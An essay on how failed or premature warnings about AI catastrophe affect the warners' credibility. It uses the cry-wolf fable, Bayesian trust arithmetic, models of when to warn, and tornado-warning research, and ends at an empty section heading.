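# The loss of credibility when urgent AI safety warnings do not come true on time

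## The worry about failed warnings, and the terms needed to discuss it

People who warn of a disaster ask for trust before the evidence is in. If the disaster does not come when they said it would, they may lose some of that trust, and people may ignore their next warning even if it is right. Raising such false alarms is commonly called crying wolf. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing great harm, the worry is about warnings that AI could soon escape human control or even end human life.

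In 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs the AI:Futures and Responsibility Programme at the University of Cambridge, worried that campaigners about AI risk might have succeeded too soon. Many prominent AI scientists and company heads had just signed public statements about the risk, and political leaders had promised to examine it. He accepted that AI able to threaten human survival could arrive within ten years, but he expected it to take longer, perhaps 15 to 40 years. He imagined a 2028 in which AI has brought the benefits its makers promised, along with familiar kinds of harm, and humanity has survived. In this scenario, people remember the alarm of 2023 as a failed prophecy, the way many remember *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study of a world running short of resources. The real danger begins at about the same time, when the support of political leaders matters most. He did not think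 the campaigners had been wrong to speak, and wrote that early alarm might turn out to be necessary even with decades to go.

The main reply Ó hÉigeartaigh received was that nobody would feel deceived. If transformative AI were 20 or 30 years off, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, and people would sense that more was coming. He called this plausible to likely, and a strong argument against his concern. Another reader doubted it, because people who used the systems, benefited from them, and saw no catastrophe could just as well decide that the doomsayers had tried to slow down something wonderful and harmless.

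Events in 2025 gave the doubter some support. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and many users found it a letdown despite its record benchmark scores. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a collection of interviews for MIT Technology Review, recounts that David Sacks, the Trump administration's lead official on AI, then declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent human-level AI "effectively proven wrong". The charge therefore came three years ahead of Ó hÉigeartaigh's schedule, while AI was still improving. But both men served in a government that wanted faster AI development, and their verdict is poor evidence of what the wider public had concluded.

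### The boy in the fable was lying

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy repeatedly tricks the villagers into running to save his flock from a wolf that is not there. When a wolf does come, they ignore his cries, and it eats the sheep. The moral of the Greek version is that nobody believes liars even when they tell the truth. Samuel Croxall, an 18th-century English editor of the fables, applied the lesson to politics. He asked how people would know when to guard against real public dangers if they had heard of imaginary ones until the cry went stale, a problem that can arise even when nobody has lied.

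Modern usage has followed Croxall. Katja Grace, who writes the blog World Spirit Sock Stack, has observed that people now apply the phrase to anyone who was openly alarmed about something that turned out fine, with little suggestion of deceit. But the fable's conclusion, that the villagers should stop listening, depends on the deceit. A boy who shouts for fun shouts whether or not there is a wolf, so his shouting carries no information about wolves and the villagers lose nothing by ignoring it. An honest lookout who shouts whenever he sees a grey shape at dusk will often be wrong, but some grey shapes are wolves, so villagers who stop listening to him lose information. After ten mistakes, they have learned something about his eyesight, or about how faint a shape he thinks worth a shout, but very little about his honesty.

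Some critics think the AI warnings resemble the boy's. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* gives Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as its first example of "panic marketing", in which a company talks up the danger of its own product. That suspicion is reasonable for a man with something to sell, but it fits the researchers much less well. The 20 people interviewed for MIT Technology Review spoke after the disappointment over GPT-5, when their cause had become less fashionable in Washington, and they still held that human-level AI was both possible and extremely dangerous. Several were glad of the apparent delay; "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. A person selling panic has little reason to welcome a postponement. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), published in The Atlantic the month GPT-5 was released, likewise described the people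 giving these warnings as growing more panicked. Sincere people can still be badly wrong, but the complaint against them is then about their judgement.

### Four outcomes that people lump together

The remark that a warning "didn't come true" can cover four quite different situations.

In the simplest case, a **failed warning**, the stated date has passed and the event has not happened. For example, a mechanic tells a customer that her car will not last until summer, but in September she is still driving it, having done nothing to it. "Failed" means only that the event did not happen by the stated date. Whether the mechanic was careless depends on what he could see under the bonnet and how sure he claimed to be.

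A warning may also be **not yet due**. A dentist says a tooth will have to come out within five years, and after one painless year the patient tells his friends the dentist was wrong. Much of the impatience with AI warnings is of this kind. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might be 5 to 20 years away, a range that runs to 2043. The same confusion came up over *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 forum post that urged people worried about AI to stop and rethink if the world of early 2028 felt basically like the world of 2025. One reader objected that most people he knew with fairly short forecasts thought the most likely period was 2032 to 2037. His rough estimate was that rethinking in 2028 would make no sense under about 80 percent of the predictions people had registered.

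The post still made a good point. It compared talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, an audio illusion in which a looping sound seems to rise in pitch forever. If forecasters push the date back every time it comes near, their warnings never reach a deadline and nobody can hold them to account. The remedy is to keep the original date on the record and mark any later date as a revision.

A **prevented disaster** is an event that would have happened if the warning had not moved someone to act. Suppose a plumber warns that a hard frost will burst the pipes in the loft. The owner wraps them, the frost comes, the pipes hold, and a neighbour says the wrapping was a waste of money. This is the preparedness paradox, in which successful preparation makes the danger look as if it had never been serious. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Y2K, the computer date fault that programmers worked to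 repair before 1 January 2000. But "we prevented it" is also a convenient excuse. *Consider chilling out in 2028* anticipated that if AI 2027, a widely read 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, did not come true, its defenders could say that the publicity had changed the outcome. The plumber can at least point to burst pipes in the unwrapped loft next door. With AI there is no second world to compare with ours, so anyone who claims a prevented disaster should be able to name who acted, what they did, and how that stopped it.

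Finally, a warning can be **sound at a low probability**, even if the event does not happen. Suppose a fruit grower hears that there is a 20 percent chance of frost tonight. Protecting the trees costs £1,000 and would save a crop worth £10,000. The cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent is called the cost-loss ratio, here 0.1, or 10 percent, and the precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of the event is above that ratio. The grower protects the trees and no frost comes. This does not discredit the forecaster, whose forecast implied that there would be no frost on four such nights out of five. A long run of nights could discredit him, because a calibrated forecaster's 20 percent forecasts come true about 20 percent of the time. Grace points out that an alarmist who only ever speaks of small chances could excuse any number of false alarms in this way, and she wants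 people to keep and score track records to prevent it.

Once the date has passed and nothing has happened, all of these warnings look the same from outside, except the one that is not yet due. To tell the rest apart, an audience has to know what probability the speaker gave and what people did in response, and newspaper readers seldom know either.

### What a forecast date means

Warnings about AI mostly get their dates from **timelines**, forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do whatever people can do. A "short" timeline now usually means less than about ten years, but Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that before ChatGPT people counted 10 or 20 years as short. She cites a 2016 post that took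 8,500 words to defend a chance of just over 10 percent that advanced AI would arrive by 2036. People with "long" timelines at that time saw no evidence that it would come within 30 years.

The change has not reached everyone. A reader of Toner's essay recalled that someone had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them. The question drew laughter and the reply "not in our lifetimes". A writer at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, and noted that most people would find that forecast aggressive, while most people in AI expected it far sooner. The same warning can therefore sound hysterical to one audience and complacent to another. Opinion within the field also shifts. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that runs a podcast on AI, short timelines gained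 ground in late 2024, met scepticism during 2025, and came back in early 2026, when many experts began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, meaning AI that rapidly improves AI.

A timeline should be a spread of probabilities over many years, and reducing it to a single year often misleads readers. The **median** year is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of arrival. The **mode**, or modal year, is the single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster, writing in 2026, gives AGI a 15 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 14 percent in 2028, 11 percent in 2029, 8 percent in 2030 and 6 percent in 2031, with the rest spread over later decades. Her mode is 2027. Her median is 2031, because the running total first passes 50 percent in that year. If a headline reports that she "predicts AGI in 2027" and AGI does not arrive that year, readers will think she was wrong,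 although she gave an 85 percent chance that it would not arrive in 2027.

### False alarms, misses, and what an audience does

Two measures describe the record of a warning system. The **false-alarm ratio** is the share of warnings not followed by the event. If a weather service issues 20 tornado warnings and tornadoes follow five of them, the ratio is 75 percent. A **miss** is an event that came without a warning. Reducing misses usually increases false alarms, and vice versa. Forecasters who warn on fainter signs, for example, will miss fewer tornadoes but raise more false alarms. The false-alarm ratio is close to useless for warnings of human extinction, because anyone alive to calculate it will find that every warning whose date has passed was a false alarm. The ratio would be 100 percent whether the world was safe or was very dangerous and had been lucky so far.

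**Credibility** is how far an audience believes a source. **Response** is what the audience does after a warning. People sometimes respond to a warning they don't believe, as when office workers who are sure that the fire alarm is another drill still walk down the stairs. They can also have good reason not to act on a warning from someone they believe. Suppose that in the shepherd's village, an honest boy's cry means a real wolf one time in twenty. For the shepherd, who could lose the flock, running up the hill is a hundredth as bad as the loss it might prevent, so a 5 percent chance of a wolf is reason enough to go. For neighbours with fewer sheep at stake, it is a tenth as bad, so they do better to stay at home even though they fully believe the boy.

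The **cry-wolf effect** occurs when people respond less to warnings because the events predicted in earlier warnings did not follow. Evidence that politicians have stopped acting on AI warnings would not be enough to show this effect. The politicians may have come to doubt the people who gave the warnings, or they may believe the warnings but care more about economic growth or competition with China.

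### Why the timing of a warning is a strategic choice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI abilities grow quickly while evidence about the risks comes slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. People who give warnings face a similar choice, with their credibility also at risk. If they speak early and the predicted date passes without the harm, they may lose trust that they will need later. Waiting until the danger is plain to everyone protects their reputations but may leave no time to act.

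Waiting is risky because preparation takes time. Toner's list of measures includes safety research, international agreement on which systems are too dangerous to build, and better security against the theft of advanced models. Advocates of early action argued that such work could take years or decades. If it takes fifteen years and the danger is ten years away, even a warning given today comes five years too late.

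Some people who fear a loss of trust still see a need to prepare. Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, wants much more work on AI safety and thinks that even 10 to 20 years "is not a lot". He objects to claims that AGI is imminent, which he expects may produce a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". He also blames these claims for a second harm, because governments and investors believed them and poured power and money into the companies building the technology.

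The warning can be made without a near date. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that the case "isn't about imminence", and Toner told the same interviewer that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, a lot of people should be working on it now. A warning without a near date cannot fail in 2028, but it is also much easier to put off acting on it, since a minister who hears "some time in the next 30 years" will probably leave the matter to a successor.

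## How much trust a failed warning should cost

When a warning fails, the audience learns something about the speaker, but usually less than it thinks. How much it learns depends on how sure the speaker claimed to be and on what kind of unreliable speaker the audience feared it might be hearing.

Suppose a new source issues a warning that does not come true. Beforehand, the audience thought it equally likely that the source was calibrated or an alarmist. If the source is calibrated, a warning from it means a 30 percent chance of the event. If it is an alarmist, it warns so freely, perhaps sincerely, that a warning means only a 2 percent chance.

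Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The audience multiplies its old odds by the chance of a failure from a calibrated source, divided by the chance of a failure from an alarmist:

new odds = 1 × (0.70 ÷ 0.98) = 0.71

Trust here means the probability that the source is the calibrated one. Odds of 0.71 to 1 put it at 42 percent, down from 50 percent. The drop is small because warnings from both kinds of source fail most of the time. Three separate failures multiply the odds by 0.71 three times and lower trust to 27 percent.

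A warning that comes true affects trust far more than one that fails. The calibrated source's warnings are 15 times as likely to come true as the other source's (30 percent against 2 percent), so one success makes up for about eight failures. Someone who warns of house fires can expect a success eventually, but someone who warns only of human extinction can never regain trust this way, because no one would be left to see the warning come true.

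All this assumes that people heard "30 percent". In the online short story *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a boy warns of a 5 percent chance of a wolf. The villagers come running, see no wolf, and conclude that he said there was one and is an alarmist. If the audience in the example hears 30 percent as 95 percent, which can easily happen when a forecast is reported in a headline, it expects a good source to fail only 5 percent of the time. One failure then multiplies the odds by 0.05 ÷ 0.98, and trust drops from 50 percent to about 5 percent. If the audience had heard 30 percent correctly, it would have taken nearly nine failures to lower trust that far.

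### When the audience should stop acting

Trust matters because it affects whether people act on a warning. Suppose the cost-loss ratio is 10 percent, as it was for the fruit grower, so the audience should act whenever the chance of harm is higher than that. To judge a new warning, the audience averages the two chances the warning could indicate, 30 percent and 2 percent, weighted by its trust.

| Failures so far | Trust in the source | Chance implied by a new warning | Worth acting? |
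|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16% | Yes |
| 1 | 42% | 13.7% | Yes |
| 2 | 34% | 11.5% | Yes |
| 3 | 27% | 9.5% | No |

Trust declines gradually, but the audience stops responding all at once, when its estimate of the chance falls below the 10 percent needed to justify acting. Nobody in this example has made a mistake. An audience that puts the chance at 9.5 percent is right to stay at home, given what it knows. But a calibrated source that gives a 30 percent chance each time will be wrong three times in a row 34 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so about one good source in three would lose its audience through bad luck. When that source issues a fourth warning, the chance is still 30 percent, three times the threshold for acting.

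How many failed warnings an audience will tolerate depends heavily on its initial trust. An audience that begins with 80 percent trust stops acting on warnings only after the seventh failure. One that begins with 30 percent has just enough trust to act on the first warning, and stops after a single failure. So two groups can watch the same warning fail, reason equally well, and disagree about whether to listen to the next one.

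A warning does the most damage when the audience mishears how likely it is to come true. An audience that mistakes a 30 percent chance for 95 percent gives the first warning a 48.5 percent chance of coming true and responds strongly. After one failure, it gives the next warning a 6.5 percent chance and does nothing. This kind of exaggeration can look like a success to the person giving the warning, because the first response is so strong.

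### Several forecasts can amount to one

Trust should fall to 27 percent only if the three failed forecasts were independent, and forecasts about AI seldom are. Suppose three researchers each extend the same trend line and give a 30 percent chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2027. If the trend doesn't continue, all three fail. In the extreme case, the forecasts always succeed or fail together, so calibrated researchers would all fail 70 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for independent forecasts. Trust should fall only to 42 percent in that extreme case, as it would after one failure, and the audience should keep acting on the warnings.

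Real forecasts are only partly independent, because forecasters read one another, use the same benchmarks and make similar guesses about investment. A critic who collects thirty failed predictions of AGI may have found thirty separate errors, or only two or three that thirty people copied. Successes should be discounted in the same way, so thirty forecasters who reached a correct answer by following the same trend deserve much less credit than thirty who reached it separately.

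A forecaster who keeps issuing new dates gets no such discount. Suppose she gives 30 percent for 2027, sees nothing happen, and then gives 30 percent for 2028. She knew about the first failure when she made the second forecast, so the second is a new test, and the probabilities of the two failures multiply in full even though the technology is the same. Critics who complain that the dates always recede therefore have some mathematical support, provided they also note how much probability the forecaster put on each date.

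### What a passed date says about the danger itself

When a predicted date passes without AGI, people learn something about when it may come, as well as about the speaker, because AGI would arrive only once. The discussion so far has treated a failed warning as evidence only about the speaker, which would be right if each warning concerned a separate event.

A forecaster might give AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50 percent chance by the end of 2030. Out of 100 equally likely futures, AGI then arrives by the end of 2027 in 20, from 2028 through 2030 in 30, and later or never in 50. If 2027 ends without AGI, the first 20 futures are ruled out. AGI arrives by the end of 2030 in 30 of the remaining 80, so the chance of AGI by that date falls from 50 percent to 37.5 percent.

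The forecaster now gives arrival by 2030 a 37.5 percent chance, down from 50 percent. But that is higher than the 30 percent she originally gave to arrival between 2028 and 2030. It is fair for a critic to say that the original forecast looks too early, and for a worried listener to say that the next three years look more dangerous than they did before.

The second point holds even for people who doubt the forecaster. Suppose an audience is evenly split between her view and that of a sceptic who gives 1 percent by 2027 and 4 percent by 2030. When 2027 ends without the predicted event, the audience's trust in her falls from 50 to about 45 percent, but its estimate for 2028 to 2030 rises from 16.5 to 18.4 percent. This is because ruling out the earlier dates makes each remaining possibility more likely. The passing of a date cannot, by itself, make the years ahead look safer than they did before.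 To conclude that they are safer, people need other evidence, such as slower progress than the forecaster expected.

The same arithmetic moves the forecaster's median, which was 2030. After a quiet 2027, it becomes the year by which she had originally given a 60 percent chance of AGI, because AGI arrives by then in 40 of the remaining 80 futures. She has to name a later year even if she has learned nothing except that AGI is not here yet, so some of what looks like moving the goalposts is only this recalculation.

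### How often an ideal lookout would be wrong

Katja Grace, who wants people to judge alarmists by their scored records, asked, in effect, how often an ideal person should cry wolf. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. She thinks that people have come to treat a single false alarm as shameful, and that this is a bad way to handle warnings because those who see a real but modest risk will be afraid to mention it.

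One reader objected that the neighbours have less at stake than the shepherd. If the cost-loss ratio is a hundredth for him and a tenth for them, he should accept up to 99 false alarms for each wolf, and they should accept up to nine. When the number falls between nine and 99, the shepherd is right to raise the alarm, but his neighbours are also right to ignore it. The reader added that by the twenty-first cry, nobody would come even if there was a wolf.

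The conflict is sharpest while the shepherd can only shout or keep quiet. If he calls out a probability instead, each neighbour can weigh it against the trouble of getting out of bed. But he wants them to come at 5 percent, so he has a reason to call out 15, and once they suspect this they will assume the true figure is lower than the one he gives. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) analyses a similar problem, in which a platform gives probability forecasts to a customer. When the platform faces only a small penalty for forecasts that depart from the truth, the customer responds less to them. That supports Grace's wish for scored records, because a public score is one way to penalise exaggeration.

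Forecasters who have to give a plain yes or no face a harder choice. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) assumes that responding to an alarm costs six villagers an hour's work, worth $10 each, and that ignoring a real wolf costs them three sheep, worth $200 each. The cost-loss ratio is then 0.1, so the boy should shout when the chance of a wolf is at least 10 percent, even though up to 90 percent of his alarms might be false. The villagers in the fable stopped responding when around 67 percent were false. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

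They then asked how a forecaster should warn such villagers. In the simplest version of their model, the share of people who comply equals the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn, so a forecaster who warns at 30 percent gets 30 percent compliance. If precautions cost almost nothing and all probabilities come up equally often, the best threshold is about 58 percent, close to the 60 percent the UK Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather.

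This case for holding back until one is fairly sure is much weaker for rare events. Roulston and Smith found that when confident forecasts are rare and the audience is very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold for issuing a warning cut the expected cost by less than 5 percent, because so few forecasts reach it. Warnings about AI catastrophe are probably of this kind. Roulston and Smith also assumed the link between false alarms and compliance, and they called its true shape poorly understood.

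### A laboratory test of numbers against advice

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) tested whether people lose less trust in a forecast that comes with a probability. In the main experiment, 240 students each played 100 rounds of a game for small sums of money. In each round, a player could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of the loss varied by round and averaged 50 percent. Some players saw the exact chance, some saw only advice ("take the cost" or "take the risk"), some saw both, and some saw neither.

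In the version most like a warning, the precaution cost 75 tokens. Paying was worthwhile only when the chance of loss was above 75 percent, and without a forecast most players took the risk. When the chance was above 75 percent, players paid 88 percent of the time if they saw only the probability, 62 percent if they saw only the advice, and 82 percent if they saw both. Advice alone did slightly better when it told people to carry on as usual.

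Bolton and Katok traced much of the difference to a cry-wolf effect. Each earlier wrong forecast cut the odds that a player would follow a forecast calling for unusual action. The odds fell by about 5 percent when players could see probabilities and by about 9 percent when they got only advice. In a second experiment, Bolton and Katok explained to players how they had calculated the advice, which weakened the effect a little but did not significantly improve the players' choices.

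A player who believed the instructions had no reason to lose trust. Bolton and Katok had truthfully told the players with advice that following it would earn them the most on average. Those players were therefore mistaken to become less responsive to it, unlike the audience in the Bayesian example, which had real doubts about the source. The game also gave clearer feedback than real life does, because players saw whether the loss would have struck even when they had paid to avoid it. The study counted a forecast as wrong if it pointed to the choice that turned out worse, whether that choice was cautious or risky. The students faced frequent, small losses and learned the outcome within seconds, so their situation was very different from that of a minister deciding about a danger that may come once.

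### When the speaker may have other motives

Nobody in that game had a reason to mislead the players. *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), by the economist Joel Sobel, studies a case in which somebody might. One person must repeatedly decide whether to trust an adviser, who may be a friend who wants what the listener wants or an enemy who wants the opposite. The adviser can prove reliable only through conduct. An enemy therefore has a reason to give accurate advice for a while, build up trust, and then exploit it with one profitable lie.

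*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives a worked example of the same kind of behaviour. In each term, a board can hire a safe candidate worth 0.5 to it, or an able one worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he does not. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the able candidate prefers the same policy. For a single term, it should hire the safe candidate. Over five terms, it can do better by starting with the able one, because even if he dislikes the policy, he will follow it for the first three terms to keep the job. In the fourth term there is an even chance that he follows it, and in the fifth he does as he pleases. Similarly, a speaker's good early record is weak evidence of good motives while the speaker still has something to gain from being trusted.

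In Sobel's model, an adviser caught in a false statement loses all credibility. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise the usual pattern in models of this type as trust-building followed by exploitation, "which destroys trust thereafter". This result depends on the adviser knowing the truth, which makes any false warning a lie. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to advisers whose information is unreliable. A wrong statement may then be an honest error, and dishonest advisers can mislead people repeatedly without being fully found out. AI forecasters have very unreliable information about dates, so one failed forecast is poor evidence that the forecaster lied. For the same reason, a company that exaggerates for profit is hard to catch.

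Both models also assume that an honest adviser tells the truth. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) dropped that assumption. Its honest adviser cares only about good decisions, now and later, but knows that the listener suspects her of bias. Suppose the listener thinks she is equally likely to be an honest adviser who is right 80 percent of the time or a biased one who always warns. Danger and safety are equally likely beforehand. If she warns and the danger proves real, trust in her still falls, from 50 to 44 percent, because a biased adviser was more likely than an honest one to give that warning. If the danger does not appear, trust falls to 17 percent.

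In the Bayesian example at the start, the audience learned only from what followed a warning, not from the source's choice to warn. Morris's version is closer to the truth for people whom an audience already regards as professional pessimists, and it gives them a reason to stay silent besides the risk of being wrong. He shows that if an honest adviser cares enough about her future influence, her advice may carry no information.

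### Whether to warn now or save the credibility

The choice between warning now and waiting can be reduced to one inequality. Let *p* be the chance that the event happens soon, and *q* the chance that it happens later if it does not happen soon. Suppose a warning does the same amount of good in either period if the event follows. If an early warning fails, the speaker's later warning loses a fraction *d* of the response it would have had.

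By warning now she gains *p*, the chance that the early warning is needed. She loses *d* of the later response, but this matters only if the event does not come soon and does come later, which has a chance of (1 − *p*) × *q*. Warning now is therefore better when

*d* < *p* ÷ ((1 − *p*) × *q*)

If a warning has a 5 percent chance of being right now and a 50 percent chance later, the break-even loss is 0.05 ÷ (0.95 × 0.5), or about 10.5 percent of the later response. If a failed warning would reduce the later response by more than that, it is better to wait.

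| Chance now (*p*) | Break-even if *q* = 20% | Break-even if *q* = 50% | Break-even if *q* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 26% | 10.5% | 5.8% |
| 20% | always warn | 50% | 28% |
| 30% | always warn | 86% | 48% |

"Always warn" means that warning now is better even if everyone would ignore a later warning should this one fail. The case for waiting is strongest for someone who thinks the danger is unlikely now and very likely later, which is roughly the view of people who expect dangerous AI in the 2030s or 2040s.

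The size of *d* depends heavily on whether the audience takes in the probability the speaker gives. Suppose the audience is evenly divided between trusting her and thinking her warnings worthless. If it correctly hears "5 percent", one failed warning should lower its trust from 50 to 48.7 percent. If its response to her warnings falls in proportion, she loses 2.6 percent of that response, well below the break-even of 10.5 percent. If the audience hears "95 percent" instead, she loses about 90 percent and should have kept quiet.

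The assumption of equal benefits matters nearly as much, and it can be wrong in either direction. An early warning leaves more time to prepare. If that makes it twice as useful, the break-even doubles to 21 percent. But people may barely respond to a 5 percent chance. If an early warning gets only a tenth of the response that a later one would, the break-even drops to about 1 percent, and even the reasonable loss of 2.6 percent is too much. Expecting to be ignored now is therefore a better argument for waiting than fear of being wrong.

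The inequality also leaves out the cost of precautions. If they cost 1 percent of the loss they would prevent, the break-even in the main example falls from 10.5 to 8.6 percent. If they cost more than 5 percent, the early warning is not worth giving. When an audience lumps all AI safety researchers together, one researcher's failed warning also lowers the response to the others, so a speaker who counts only her own reputation will warn too readily.

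Finally, the inequality assumes that waiting does not weaken a speaker's later warning. Smirnov and Starkov (2020), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, studied a forecaster who knows how competent he is, cares about his reputation, and chooses when to speak. In their model, his reputation slowly improves while he says nothing, and any forecast damages it in the short run. But earlier forecasts are more credible, and later ones do more damage. A forecaster who waits to protect his reputation may therefore give people more reason to doubt him when he does speak.

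## What repeated false alarms do to people's response

Whether to warn early or wait depends on how much a failed warning reduces people's response to later ones. Nobody has measured this for warnings about AI, but researchers have measured it for tornadoes, icy roads and workplace alarms, where warnings are frequent enough to study. Experiments usually find a cry-wolf effect, though often a modest one. Field studies have found anything from a large effect to none.

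Shlomo Breznitz, a stress psychologist at the University of Haifa, threatened people in his laboratory with painful shocks and then cancelled the shocks. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he found that every false alarm lowered people's trust in the warning system. His 1984 book, *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*, became the starting point for modern research, which holds that people become complacent once a warning system loses credibility.

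Warnings can lose credibility without people responding to them less, but research on workplace alarms suggests that false alarms change what people do as well as what they believe. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) explains that designers of alarms for aviation, health care and industrial plants worry more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm, so they set the alarms to go off at the slightest deviation, and most of the alarms turn out to be false. Operators who get many false alarms tend to trust the system less, react more slowly and respond less often. But these operators can often judge the situation for themselves, which is much harder for a family that hears a siren at night.

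### Tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service issues a tornado warning when a tornado seems imminent or is already there, and most people in the area are supposed to take shelter at once. About three in four of these warnings are false alarms, so if the cry-wolf effect is strong anywhere outside a laboratory, it should be strong for tornado warnings.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of tornado warnings that were false. After allowing for other influences, such as the tornado's strength and the length of the advance warning, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. A rise of one standard deviation in the ratio, roughly the gap between an average area and a fairly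 bad one, was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries.

Simmons and Sutter also compared this effect with the benefit of earlier warnings and found the two about equal. The Weather Service therefore could not expect to save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by doing the opposite.

These effects are large, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe anyone ignoring a warning. Deaths are an indirect measure of response, because people can die even after taking shelter or survive without it. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from other areas in ways that a statistical model does not capture.

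For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households in counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning and asked people what they had done. They completed 804 interviews after 17 events between 2008 and 2010, finishing the calls for each event within a month, while memories were fresh. They also looked up each county's actual false-alarm ratio over about three years.

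Households in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. The results imply that where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, a household's odds of taking some protective action were about 18 percent lower, and its odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39 percent lower. Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct statistical evidence that the ratio affects protective behaviour, but they urged caution. The simple correlation between the ratio and sheltering was only about −0.2, so the ratio alone explained about 4 percent of the variation in who sheltered. Having no family emergency plan lowered the odds of acting about as much as a 38-point rise in the ratio.

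Trainor and colleagues found that the true ratio of false alarms in an area predicted whether people acted on warnings, even though people did not know that ratio. Asked to rate how often false alarms happened in their area on a scale from 1 to 10, about 65 percent of respondents answered 1 or 2, although the true ratio in most areas was above 50 percent. Once the researchers took other factors into account, the true ratio did not predict people's estimates of it, and those estimates did not predict whether people acted.

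People may learn from false alarms without keeping count of them. It is also possible that the false alarms had no effect, and that the counties with many of them differed in some other way that made people less likely to shelter. Both explanations fit the survey results, and the sample was far from ideal. Only 11 percent of the sampled households took part, all by landline, and 31 percent of the respondents were over 65. Fourteen of the 17 events involved a real tornado, which may have made people feel that warnings were usually right.

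Ripberger and colleagues (2015) surveyed people about how accurate they thought tornado warnings were, instead of using the official record. Respondents who thought the Weather Service raised many false alarms trusted it less, and those who trusted it less were less inclined to respond to a future tornado. The same pattern held for respondents who thought it missed many tornadoes. These results fit what Breznitz's work suggested, but the survey measured only what people said they would do. Distrust may also lead people to perceive more false alarms, because Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local forecasters rated false alarms as rarer.

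The largest of these surveys found no cry-wolf effect. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states in 2016. About a quarter of them lived in mobile homes, which offer little protection. On average, almost 90 percent of the tornado warnings in the respondents' counties over the previous five years had been false. Neither this percentage nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Respondents who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act, and so were those who thought the alerts were accurate. People who follow the weather closely may both notice more false alarms and take warnings more seriously.

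The survey was large, so this result deserves weight, but the false alarm ratio was a crude measure. About 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. A county with two false warnings in five years has a ratio of 100 percent, the same as a county with 20 false warnings and no tornado, although people in the first county have had much less chance to tire of warnings.

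### Why the tornado studies disagree

Forecasters and the public mean different things by a false alarm. The Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. If a funnel cloud passes over a family's street but touches down only in the next county, outside the warned area, the warning counts as a false alarm, though the family may be very glad they got it. If a tornado touches down in an empty field 15 miles away but inside the warned area, the warning counts as a success, though the family spent half an hour in the bathroom and saw only rain.

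When Trainor and colleagues asked people to describe a false alarm for a tornado, 41 percent described a reasonable warning that did not work out, such as one for a funnel cloud that never reached the ground. Another 35 percent described a warning given without good cause, and a few of them suspected deceit, including one who said of the forecasters that "they lied to us". About 7 percent thought of tests and faulty sirens, and 2 percent said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. The Weather Service does not tell the public afterwards which warnings were false, so people have to decide for themselves. Those who consider a near miss a reasonable warning have little reason to ignore the next warning.

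The official ratio is therefore a poor measure of what people have experienced, and a poor measure can hide a real effect. This makes the southeastern survey's finding of no effect weaker evidence than it looks. Flawed field data can also produce a false effect, because the places where forecasts are wrong most often may differ in wealth, housing or exposure to danger. The studies also measured response in different ways. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, Trainor's team and Lim and colleagues relied on what people remembered doing, and Ripberger's team asked about an imaginary tornado.

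Older research on tornadoes and other hazards mostly found no effect of false alarms on people's response. Trainor and colleagues cite studies of hurricanes and floods in which earlier false alarms did not seem to make people less likely to respond. The field evidence as a whole makes it unlikely that people routinely stop responding after a few false alarms. It does not rule out a smaller decline, and in a tornado even a small one could lead to deaths.

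### Experiments with icy roads

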